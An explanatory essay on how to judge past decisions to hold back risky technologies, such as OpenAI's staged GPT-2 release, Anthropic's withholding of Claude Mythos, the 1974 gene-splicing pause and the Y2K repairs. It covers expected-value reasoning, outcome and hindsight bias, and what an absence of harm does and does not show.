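# Judging past decisions to hold back potentially dangerous technologies

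## What is judged when a restraint is judged

Scientists, companies and governments have sometimes held back a technology because they feared what it might do. Physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission during the Second World War. In 1974 molecular biologists paused certain gene-splicing experiments until they could agree on how to do them safely, and since 2019 AI companies have withheld some language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to write new text) from the public. People can disagree for decades about whether the benefits of such caution outweighed its drawbacks, largely because no one can count the harms it prevented.

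Observers have reached opposite verdicts on a small case from 2019, when the AI company OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its language model GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the company worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI then released the larger versions one size at a time over nine months. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the harms OpenAI feared never occurred.

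In April 2026, The Indian Express wrote in *Mythos shock* that the concerns about GPT-2 had "seemed somewhat overblown". OpenAI had already made a similar judgment in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which describes GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" relative to the system's apparent power. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, rejected this. He replied that the company had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it for its care, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, grants that no harm resulted and that the worries "look silly now", but holds that the point of going slowly was to find this out while someone could still switch the model off.

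Critics and defenders agree that no disaster followed. Critics take this as a sign that there had been little to fear, while defenders attribute it to a sensible test.

### The forms a restraint takes

A restraint decision is a choice to delay, limit or forbid the release or use of a technology because it may do serious harm. A firm that ships late because its product does not work has not made such a decision. Motives are often mixed, and outsiders can rarely see them. When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019, some AI researchers called the decision a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt, MIT Technology Review reported. But a doubtful motive settles little, because a company that wants publicity may also have a dangerous technology.

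One common form of restraint is a moratorium, a halt to a line of work or use that is usually intended to be temporary. Researchers can agree on one among themselves, as biologists did in 1974, or a government can order one. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred the AI company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, and Anthropic responded by cutting off access for everyone (Kahn, 2026).

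In a staged release, a developer releases a technology in steps of increasing capability or access and checks for harm between steps. With restricted access, the developer gives the technology only to chosen users. A developer can also refuse to release the technology at all.

A single decision can combine several of these forms. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it had no plan to make the model generally available, which is a refusal. It also gave the model to eleven named partner organisations and more than 40 others for defensive security work, which is restricted access. According to a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his weblog, it hoped to release models of the same class later, once it had better safeguards. Anyone judging "the Mythos decision" has to say which of these choices they are judging.

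For AI, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) offers a finer scale, with six levels of access. Outsiders cannot use a fully closed system and may not know it exists, though DeepMind did announce its closed language model, Gopher. The next level is gradual or staged release, followed by hosted access, where people type into a web page or chat application while the model runs on the developer's machines. Access through an API, an interface that lets other people's software send requests to the model, gives researchers more to work with, and the developer can still log and cap usage. Users of a downloadable system receive the model itself, and a fully open system also includes everything else, including the training data.

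Staged release fits this scale a little awkwardly because it is a timetable for moving between levels, while the other five levels describe what outsiders can do with a system at a given time. Solaiman makes this point about GPT-2, which began as a staged release and would now count as downloadable. She also treats gating, the practice of choosing who gets access, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. Across the whole scale, more openness generally lets more outsiders audit and study a system but leaves the developer less able to control what anyone does with it.

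### Why an open release is final

The biggest difference on the scale is between API access and download, because download gives users the model's weights. Training a language model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters, until the program predicts text well. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and their final values are called the weights. Anyone with the weights and a big enough computer can run the model without asking its developer, copy it for others, or train it further on new material. Solaiman points out that download also makes it easier for users to weaken or disable safety controls such as content filters.

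A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can withdraw access after release, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it shut off both of its newest models. OpenAI could not have done this with GPT-2 after November 2019, when it published the full model with its code and weights. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model like this, and nobody can later withdraw access.

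This limits Mowshowitz's defence. OpenAI published the smaller GPT-2 models for download in stages, so it could never have switched off the ones already released. It could only decline to release the next one. That was still useful, since the larger versions were the ones it feared, but it is a weaker safeguard than an off switch.

A developer can also lose control without choosing to. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model and planned to release the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Gating has a similar weakness for downloadable systems, because researchers share files and passwords with colleagues where the developer cannot see it.

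Withholding a technology is easier to reverse than releasing it, and people deciding under uncertainty can reasonably give weight to that. But although a developer can release next year what it withheld this year, any benefits people would have had from it in the meantime are lost.

### Two questions that share a name

A decision to hold back can be judged in two ways. An ex ante judgement assesses it by what its makers knew, or could have known, when they made it. An ex post judgement assesses it by its actual effects. The ex ante standard includes what the makers could have known so that failing to investigate is no excuse, whether a laboratory saw no danger because it ran no tests or imposed a halt on a hunch without checking it.

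The answers can come apart, as they do in more ordinary decisions. Suppose an inspector closes a road bridge.

| | The closure did more good than harm | The closure did more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasonable on what was known** | She finds deep cracks and closes the bridge. A week later the empty span falls into the river. | She finds deep cracks and closes the bridge. Tests show the steel is sound, and for a month ambulances have taken the long way round. |
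| **Unreasonable on what was known** | She closes the bridge on a rumour without looking at it. It falls a week later, from a fault the rumour never mentioned. | She closes the bridge on a rumour without looking at it. It is sound, and the town has lost its road for a month. |

Most people would want to keep the inspector in the top row and replace the one in the bottom row, whether or not the bridge fell. But judging a decision by its outcome, a habit psychologists call outcome bias, makes the careful inspector whose bridge stood look foolish and the careless one whose bridge fell look wise.

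Some of the GPT-2 quarrel comes from people judging different things in this table. The Indian Express judged the outcome. Brundage mostly defended OpenAI's process, and his sharpest complaint was about the ex ante standard. He thought the company's later post set a burden of proof under which only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger could justify caution. Someone could accept everything he said about the process and still think the world would have been slightly better off if OpenAI had released the full model in February.

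A false alarm is a restraint against a danger that later evidence shows was absent or too small to warrant it. Some false alarms may not belong in the right-hand column. If the delay did little harm and people learned something useful from it, the restraint could have done more good than harm. OpenAI claimed a benefit of this sort for the last part of its staged release of GPT-2. Other groups had released larger language models by the autumn of 2019, but OpenAI said it kept to its original schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Any value that test case had does not depend on GPT-2 having been dangerous.

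### What a verdict on effects needs

The ex post question compares two worlds, of which only one happened. Write H₁ for the harm that the technology did with the restraint in place and H₀ for the harm it would have done without it. Write B₁ and B₀ for the benefits in the same two worlds. The net effect of the restraint is then

(H₀ − H₁) − (B₀ − B₁).

The first bracket is the harm avoided and the second is the cost of delay. Observers can measure H₁ and B₁, at least roughly, but they have to estimate H₀ and B₀. All parties agree that H₁ was close to zero for GPT-2, but they still can't determine how much harm was avoided, because that depends on H₀, which nobody observed.

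Judging a restraint therefore requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without it. In technology, that depends largely on what other people would have done. If a rival would have published the same thing a month later, the restraint could have prevented at most about a month of harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) notes that two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) focuses on actors who are capable of using a released model but not of building one. Withholding a model can stop these actors as long as nobody else supplies them with one.

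Holding back a technology may also change what other groups do. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 375* (2024) that he suspects the slow release of GPT-2 led more groups to build and publish copies than an ordinary release would have, because people wanted to prove the company wrong. If he is right, those copies are poor evidence of what would have appeared if OpenAI had released the model normally.

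Estimates of the harm avoided depend on the baseline. People wrote spam and fake news long before language models, so the relevant quantity is the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. A feared misuse can therefore be real and still contribute almost nothing to H₀.

The losses from delay are the benefits missed and the harms left unprevented because a technology came later. It matters who bears them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in October 2026 that the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead by keeping its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June. That loss fell on Anthropic. Whether the public lost anything comparable depends on things like how many software flaws went unrepaired because the people responsible for them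 had no access to the model. Solaiman adds an easily overlooked harm, that closed systems concentrate power in the few organisations that can build them.

Finally, judging a delay requires knowing what people did with the time. A delay that nobody uses may only postpone the harm. OpenAI's 2019 account named three uses for its nine-month delay: the company would analyse risks and benefits as the models grew, researchers would have a chance to work on countermeasures, and the public would get used to trusting text a little less. An evaluator can check whether each of these happened, although the last would be hard to measure. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years, which suggests that very short pauses allow little of it.

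Holding back Mythos was supposed to give defenders a head start, a period in which they had a capability that attackers lacked. In April 2026, Willison thought that extra time for trusted security teams was a reasonable trade-off. That was a fair ex ante judgement. An ex post judgement has to wait until what those teams found and repaired can be counted and compared with what attackers could already do.

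It is also hard to know when to stop counting a restraint's effects. Clark writes that every misuse OpenAI listed for GPT-2 eventually happened, mostly with far better systems that came years later. Solaiman's timelines show developers closing or limiting their language models more often after GPT-2 than before it. If the staged release helped cause that shift, its largest effects, good or bad, may fall well outside the nine months that people usually argue about.

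The cases below differ a good deal in how much of this evidence survives.

| Case | Date | Who decided | Danger feared | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about nuclear fission | From 1940 | Physicists, later the US government | A German atomic bomb | About five years |
| Recombinant DNA (gene splicing) | July 1974 | Molecular biologists | New disease-causing microbes escaping from laboratories | About seven months, then safety rules |
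| Genetically modified crops in Europe | From 1998 | European Union governments | Harm to health and the environment | About six years for new approvals |
| Nuclear power after the Fukushima accident | From 2011 | Governments, among them Germany and Japan | Another reactor accident | Permanent in Germany; years for most Japanese reactors |
| Bird flu transmission experiments | January 2012 | Influenza researchers | Escape or misuse of a more transmissible virus | About a year |
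| Funding for work that could make certain viruses more dangerous | October 2014 | US government | A laboratory-made pandemic | About three years |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | OpenAI | Fake news, impersonation, automated abuse | Nine months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 2026, announced in April | Anthropic | Attackers finding and exploiting software flaws | About four months until models of its class became generally available |
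| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | US Commerce Department, then Anthropic | Threats to national security | 18 days until the order was lifted |

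## Judging a decision by what was known at the time

None of the people who made these decisions could look up how much harm they were about to avoid. They had to weigh a chance of harm against a cost they were almost sure to pay. Judging them ex ante means asking whether they weighed the two sensibly, and the simplest way to do it is to compare expected values, that is, losses multiplied by their probabilities. A restraint is warranted when

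p × r × L > C.

Here p is the chance that full release would lead to serious harm, L is the size of that harm, r is the share of the expected harm that the restraint removes, and C is the benefit the decision-makers could expect to lose through delay (B₀ − B₁ in the earlier notation). The left side is the harm they could expect to avoid (H₀ − H₁).

Suppose a company estimates a 2% chance that releasing a technology will cause serious harm, which it values at $10 billion, and thinks a delay would reduce that risk by 30%. The delay would then prevent an average of $60 million in harm (0.02 × 0.3 × $10 billion). If the delay costs $40 million, holding back saves $20 million on average, even though full release has a 98% chance of causing no serious harm.

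Suppose 1,000 companies in this position all hold back. In 980 cases, full release would have been harmless. In 14, the harm happens despite the delay, and in six, the delay prevents it. Together the companies spend $40 billion to avoid $60 billion of harm, which is worthwhile overall, but 994 of them each spend $40 million without preventing any harm.

The verdict depends heavily on p, the chance of harm. With the other figures fixed, release and restraint come out equal at a p of about 1.3%, so someone who puts p at 1% should favour release, but someone who puts it at 2% should favour restraint. Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely. The verdict depends just as much on r. If a rival is about to publish something equivalent, the delay might remove only 10% of the danger, and the expected harm avoided falls to $20 million.

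The rule also ignores alternatives other than full release, such as a cheaper restraint that might have removed the same share of the danger. It treats one loss of $10 billion as no worse than a thousand losses of $10 million, though many people would pay extra to avoid the single large one. But it rightly focuses the argument on how much was at risk and how likely the harm was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the decision researcher Ward Edwards, who wrote that a decision is a bet and that its quality depends on "the stakes and the odds".

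### The value of waiting to learn

The rule so far assumes that the company decides only once. Often it can hold back now and decide again later with better information, but it cannot take back a full release of something like open weights. Economists analyzed this asymmetry in the 1970s while studying whether to develop wilderness. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry that year showed that waiting has extra value when a decision-maker may learn something before taking an irreversible step. Even someone who does not mind risk and cares only about average outcomes should count this value.

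Economists call this quasi-option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises on economic policy, lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. People who defend a delay usually talk about the first two, but the case for delay also depends heavily on the third.

Suppose the technology in the example will bring $300 million in benefits if the company releases it now and $260 million if it waits. Releasing now has an expected value of $100 million, since the expected harm is 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million. The value of waiting depends on the test the company can run in the meantime. Assume that the company cancels the release if the test finds a danger, and that the test never gives a false alarm.

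| What the test can do | Expected value of waiting | Compared with releasing now |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60 million | $40 million worse |
| Detect 30% of dangerous technologies | About $118 million | About $18 million better |
| Detect every dangerous technology | About $255 million | About $155 million better |

If the test is useless, the company pays $40 million for the delay and then faces the same gamble as before. The middle row is almost the same as the original example, but its gain is a little under $20 million because the company also gives up the benefits of any technology it cancels.

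A delay can also reduce harm without teaching anyone about the danger, as when defenders use a head start to repair flaws. That benefit belongs in r, and an evaluator who also counts it as a value of waiting counts it twice.

Arrow and Fisher's result does not carry over easily to technology. They assumed that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land, as Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value*, but people learn much about a new technology by using it. If the company can find out how people will misuse its product only by letting some of them have it, a complete halt stops the learning as well as the harm, and the company may learn more from a small or reversible release. The result is also most reliable for all-or-nothing choices, and often fails when the decision-maker can choose how much to release, as in a staged release. Waiting can also do irreversible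 harm, because a patient who dies before a treatment arrives gains nothing from its later approval.

### What knowing the outcome does to a judge

Anyone applying the rule years later has to estimate p as it looked at the time, despite already knowing what happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how well people manage this. He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible endings. Four other groups did the same after reading the account with an added sentence saying which ending had occurred, and each group was told a different one. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an ending a higher probability if they had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

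Some of that shift could be reasonable, since learning how a war ended may teach a person how such wars tend to go. Fischhoff's next two experiments are more troubling for ex ante judgement. He asked new participants to answer as if they did not know the ending, and asked others to guess the answers of students who had never learned it. The difference hardly shrank, to 9.2 and 8.7 points respectively. Participants attributed what they had just learned to their earlier selves and to students who could not have known it.

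FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat this work, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found an effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. The two later attempts failed. In one of them, reported in *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues tested 431 people in Brazil and found a pooled effect of only 0.12. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found an average effect of 0.39 across 95 studies. Hindsight bias is probably real, but it is smaller and less dependable than its fame suggests.

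Hindsight bias may also depend on what people have to judge. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated events as less foreseeable after learning the outcome, the reverse of the usual finding. Yet their memories of their own forecasts still shifted towards what had happened. This is a good reason to trust a forecast written down beforehand over anyone's memory of it, including the decision-maker's.

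Outcome bias, which made the careful bridge inspector look foolish, is a different mistake, because people can make it even when they know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey isolated it by giving 20 University of Pennsylvania students a set of medical decisions and stating the odds in each. In one, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said outcomes should not count, but all seven had shown the bias.

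Another of their experiments is closer to a decision to hold back a technology, because it tested how people judge someone who takes the safer option. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. When he took the $200, participants rated his decision at 15.1 on a scale from −30 to 30 if they read that the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 if they read that it would have won, though his options were the same in both versions. A company that holds back a technology has also taken the safer option, and observers who come to believe that full release would have gone well are likely to rate its decision lower in the same way. They have weaker grounds for that belief than the participants had, because the participants were told how the gamble would have turned out and nobody can observe the result of a release that didn't happen.

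Outcome bias has held up better than hindsight bias. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version and so, as in real life, could not compare outcomes. The effect was d = 1.10 when a physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. It was 0.64 among the 44 participants who said the outcome should not count, but that estimate is rough because the group was so small. The study used a single scenario and had no group that was not told the outcome, so it cannot show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

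The bias also affects whom people trust with later decisions. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let a classmate choose between two decks of cards on their behalf. Students became more willing after the classmate won and less willing after a loss, even in a version where the losing classmate had reasoned better about which deck to try next. People may likewise trust a developer's next warning less if its last cautious decision looks foolish in hindsight, however good its reasons were.

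### Whether luck should count

Most of the people in Aiyer and colleagues' study would not have called this a bias. When asked whether they should take the outcome into account, they gave average answers above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Some philosophers think this view has some merit.

Nagel (1976) and Bernard Williams, in papers both titled *Moral luck*, argued that ordinary moral judgement depends heavily on things outside people's control. Williams imagined a painter modelled on Gauguin who abandons his family for his art, and held that we will judge him differently depending on whether he succeeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) gives a case closer to risky technology. Two drivers forget to have their brakes checked, and the brakes fail on both cars, but only one driver finds a child in the road. Most people blame that driver more, yet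 most also accept that we should judge others only for what they can control, and neither driver controlled where the child was. If it is right to blame that driver more, then a developer whose release ends in disaster has done something worse than one who took the same gamble and caused no harm. Likewise, a decision to hold back a technology is worse if it leads to deaths and brings no benefit than if the identical decision does little harm.

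One reply, which the encyclopedia traces to Norvin Richards and Michael Zimmerman, separates what people are responsible for from how much blame they deserve. Only the unlucky driver is responsible for a death, but both drivers were equally careless. This seems the right way to treat restraints. A government that bans a harmless product is responsible for the resulting losses and may owe people an apology or compensation, but whether it decided badly depends on what it had reason to believe.

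The experiments give this reply some support. When people consider a lucky and an unlucky agent side by side, the vast majority judge them alike, according to Kneer and Skoczeń in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*. The difference appears mainly when people see only one of the two. In the first of their ten experiments, participants read about a farmer who skipped flood protection for her workers' lodgings and spent the money on better kitchens. Some then read that the river stayed low, and others that an unforeseen storm had killed a worker and his two children. Those who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely and the farmer more negligent, and blamed her more. Their changed views of what she had reason to believe and how negligent she had been accounted for much of the extra blame. But changed views of her negligence and of how likely a flood had really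 been accounted for only about a third of the extra punishment they wanted, so outcomes seem to have some direct effect on the penalties people choose.

A more practical argument for judging by outcomes is that they reveal carelessness. Nobes (2023) found that people consider someone who causes an accident more negligent when the results are worse, and raised the possibility that this is rational updating rather than bias. Baron and Hershey accept part of this. When a judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, the outcome is a fair clue to it, especially if the decision-maker has reason to hide the truth. Outsiders judging an AI company are often in that position. But the clue is weak for rare dangers, since a harm with a 2% chance usually won't happen, whether or not the estimate was sound. It also becomes less useful as better evidence comes out. Once investigators know that both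 drivers skipped the brake check, they learn nothing more about how careful either one was from the presence of a child in the road.

Kneer and Skoczeń also found that the distortion shrank somewhat when people estimated the probability before learning the outcome, or when they were asked to imagine other endings. It shrank most when an expert told them what the probability had actually been. For past decisions to hold back a technology, the closest substitute for that expert's statement is an estimate made at the time, preferably by someone with no stake in the decision.

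### What the decision-makers had to find out

If we set outcomes aside, so that the absence of harm cannot show that a restraint was unreasonable, anyone who felt afraid may seem beyond criticism. The formula is easy to abuse because L has no upper limit. If someone imagines a harm of $10 trillion, a one-in-50,000 chance of it is more than enough to reach the same $60 million, and no amount of experience is likely to show that the true chance was one in 500,000.

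This is why judging a decision by what was known at the time must also take into account what people could have known. Criminal law makes a similar distinction. Under the US Model Penal Code, as Kneer and Skoczeń describe it, a reckless person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person should have been aware of the risk. The same test can apply to caution. A laboratory that could easily have learned that its technology was safe but never tried has been negligent towards the people who would have used it.

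How hard a decision-maker should have tried to find out more depends on how much the answer was worth. Suppose the company that put p at 2% was averaging two possibilities it thought equally likely, 3% and 1%. Holding back without further study is worth $20 million on average. If a quick study could show which figure was right, the company would hold back at 3%, gaining $50 million, and release at 1%, with no gain or loss. That averages $25 million, so the study is worth up to $5 million. A company that declined to spend $1 million on it made a mistake, even if holding back was the better choice on the evidence it had. If the two possibilities had been 2.5% and 1.5%, the company would have held back either way, and critics could not fault it for skipping the study.

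The same reasoning applies to every term in the formula. A developer that fears misuse can have people try to misuse the technology, and compare the results with what they manage using existing tools. It can find out how close its rivals are before claiming that a delay will remove much of the danger. It should also ask the people waiting for the technology what they will lose from a delay, which is easy to neglect because they rarely take part in the decision.

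When a danger is first noticed, there may be no evidence to consult, and a short halt can be reasonable on little more than a plausible account of how the harm might happen. The longer the halt lasts, the weaker this justification becomes, because the decision-makers have had more chances to gather evidence. An evaluator should therefore judge a long halt at its start and again at each point where the decision-makers could have run a test or reconsidered.

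None of this requires overwhelming proof of danger, which Brundage accused OpenAI of demanding. The arithmetic supports his objection, since the company in the example needed only good reason to put the chance of harm above about 1.3%. People who want to release a technology should also provide evidence about the same quantities, and they have less excuse for not gathering it when the release can't be reversed.

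## What the absence of harm does and does not show

Arguments about a past restraint usually start from the observation that nothing terrible happened. There are four possible explanations for this: the danger never existed, the restraint removed it, the harm is still to come, or the harm happened without anyone noticing it or tracing it to its cause. The restraint was a false alarm only if the danger was absent or very small, but observers can't distinguish between these explanations on the day a halt ends.

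### Telling the explanations apart

To distinguish an absent danger from a prevented one, an evaluator can look at places where nobody took the precaution. The US swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976 is an unusually clear example, although vaccination is a different kind of precaution from holding back a technology. That January, a new strain of swine flu made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole US population. About 40 million of some 200 million Americans had been vaccinated when officials suspended the campaign in December, and no epidemic came. If the virus had spread abroad and spared the United States, supporters of the campaign could have credited the vaccine. But the virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, according to Hansen and Tickner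 in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, and American vaccinations cannot explain its absence from other countries.

Researchers can also test the feared hazard directly, as biologists later did in the laboratory for gene splicing. With an AI model, they can compare what people can do with and without access to the model.

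Ruling out a delayed harm requires some idea of how long it would take to appear. By 2013, most scientific reviews had concluded that mobile phones were probably harmless over less than ten years of use. Many still advised caution, because some chronic diseases take longer than that to develop. Misuse of a technology can also be delayed, for example because people need time to learn what they can do with it. It can also arrive with a later, better version, as Jack Clark says happened with the misuses OpenAI feared from GPT-2. In that case the general warning was right, but that doesn't show the earlier version was dangerous.

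Unseen harm is the hardest to rule out because someone has to look for it. The swine flu vaccine appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, in about one in 100,000 to 200,000 recipients, compared with a rate below one in a million among everyone else. Few doctors would have seen even two cases, and the pattern emerged only because a national agency was collecting reports. Some misuse is even harder to count. Fake product reviews, for example, work only if readers think they are real, so the most successful ones are the least likely to be counted.

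### How much one quiet release is worth

Even when developers release a technology without restrictions, the absence of visible harm is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In a hypothetical group of 2,000 technologies, half are risky and half are safe. Each risky one has a 10% chance of causing visible harm when released, and each safe one has a 0.1% chance. If developers release them all once without restrictions, about 900 risky ones and 999 safe ones will cause no visible harm. A technology picked at random from those 1,899 has a 47% chance of being risky (900 ÷ 1,899), down only slightly from 50% before the release.

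This applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Each further release without observed harm multiplies the odds that the technology is risky by 0.9 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.90. After 29 such releases, the chance that it is risky falls below 5%. The next table compares this with two less favourable situations. In one, observers notice only half of the harms. In the other, a restraint prevents 90% of the harm that either kind of technology would have done.

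| Quiet releases or periods | No restraint, all harm noticed | No restraint, half the harm noticed | Restraint that prevents 90% of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 47% | 49% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 38% | 48% |
| 29 | 5% | 19% | 43% |

Under the restraint, it would take 296 quiet periods to get below 5%. If the restraint were perfect, no number would be enough, because a risky technology causes no more harm than a safe one when neither is used. The better a restraint works, the less evidence its quiet record provides about whether it was needed.

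A single harmful release, by contrast, would raise the chance that the technology is risky from 50% to 99%. A disaster is much stronger evidence than the absence of one, at least when people can tell what caused it.

The table's figures also hold only if the releases are independent, and releases often aren't. If 29 companies release similar products in the same year, all 29 products may stay harmless because criminals have not yet learned to use that kind of product. In that case, the 29 releases provide little more evidence than one would.

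What people should believe after a release without visible harm also depends on what they believed before it. If a risky technology has a 10% chance of causing visible harm, someone who was 90% sure that the technology was risky should still be 89% sure after one quiet release, and someone who put the chance at 10% should now put it at 9%. They still disagree almost as much as before, and neither is being stubborn. A quiet release is much stronger evidence against a prediction of near-certain harm. If a risky technology had a 90% chance of causing visible harm, one quiet release would cut the chance that it was risky from 50% to 9%.

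### The Year 2000 repairs

People made similarly confident predictions about the Year 2000 bug, or Y2K. Early programmers had written years with two digits to save storage space, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s, many people expected widespread failures on 1 January 2000, in lifts and factory equipment as well as accounting systems. Governments and companies spent heavily on checks and repairs. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) cites estimates of A$12 billion for Australia, which he suspects is too high, and as much as US$500 billion for the world. In the first hour of the new year, the most serious failure reported from Australia or New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. Judging the repairs afterwards poses the same problem as judging a decision to hold back a technology.

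John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's Y2K effort, credited the repairs with preventing serious failures. He said in January 2000 that if everyone had stopped work on the problem two years earlier, the world as people knew it would have ended. Quiggin responds by looking at countries that did little. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems, which most Y2K campaigners thought they did inadequately. Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. In November 1999 a quasi-official British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to stay out of Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. None of these countries suffered serious failures. Small businesses and schools that had made no preparations also had few problems, if any.

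The absence of serious failures in unprepared countries is strong evidence against predictions like Koskinen's. Assume that an unprepared country had an 80% chance of obvious and serious failures if he was right, and almost no chance if he was wrong. Starting from even odds, one unprepared country without such failures lowers the chance that he was right to about 17%. Three such countries, if their outcomes are independent, lower it to under 1%.

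But these countries may not have been independent, or even unprepared. If Italian banks ran software that American suppliers had already fixed, Italy benefited from the repairs without paying for them. Quiggin considers this "piggybacking" explanation and finds it hard to square with the official account, in which people had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia could not have piggybacked too. That is a good question about Australia's spending, but it doesn't settle what would have happened if no country had made the repairs. Italy may have been right to spend little only because other countries were paying for the repairs.

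Other defenders of the repairs said the countries with few problems depended less on computers. Quiggin calls this absurd for a country like Italy, and points out that less advanced countries, with more old mainframes, should have had worse problems.

The US government's final report suggested that some of the harm had gone unseen, because firms rarely report faults they fix quickly. In surveys before the new year, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public knew about almost none of them. These glitches show that the bug was real, but Quiggin argues from the same evidence that most organisations could safely have waited for something to break and then fixed it. That seems right for ordinary office systems. The comparison is least informative about critical systems, because Italy repaired some of those too. Quiggin does not call the bug a hoax; he concludes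 that most of the money was wasted, and he would have kept a vigorous repair effort for critical systems.

Quiggin also makes an ex ante argument, that people could have foreseen this. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultancy Gartner Group estimated that 35% of all failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. This is a little too confident. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 was three, there was still a 5% chance of seeing none, and the expected number for 2000 would be five or six. The lack of reported critical failures in 1999 made a general collapse very unlikely, but it could not rule out a handful of serious failures in 2000.

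A proper study might have settled much of this, but the Australian government's account of the programme ran to 17 pages and the American one to about 30, and neither seriously compared costs with benefits. Quiggin attributes this to officials' incentives. An official who argued for waiting would have been blamed for any breakdown, while one who argued for full repairs could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. Opinions hardened early. Within a week of the date change, Rankin (2000) was arguing in *Rankin On Thursday* that the benefits had exceeded the costs, against people who said that consultants had invented the bug. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin found in *Y2K* that almost nobody had changed their mind.

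### An audit of alleged false alarms

One case can't show how often precautions turn out to be needless. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tried to find out by checking cases that someone had called over-regulation or an unfounded scare. They found 88 such cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts. Hansen and Tickner's 2013 chapter lists them all.

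To count as a genuine false alarm, a case had to pass two tests. Regulators must have suspected a risk and imposed some measure against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Later evidence must also have given at least "high confidence", which the audit set at 67% or more, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. The auditors relied first on reviews by international bodies, then on national ones, and then on journal articles. They upheld four of the 88 accusations. Counting the entries in the chapter's list gives this breakdown:

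| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another one | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
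| False alarm | 4 | Food irradiation |

Swine flu was one of the four cases. In another, the US government had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because it expected a leaf blight to destroy much of the crop, but the blight did far less damage than the year before. The other two cases involved limits on a technology. From 1977, the United States required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now generally agree that it does not cause bladder cancer in people. US regulators were also slow to approve irradiation, which kills germs in food, after early studies found harm in animals that ate irradiated food.

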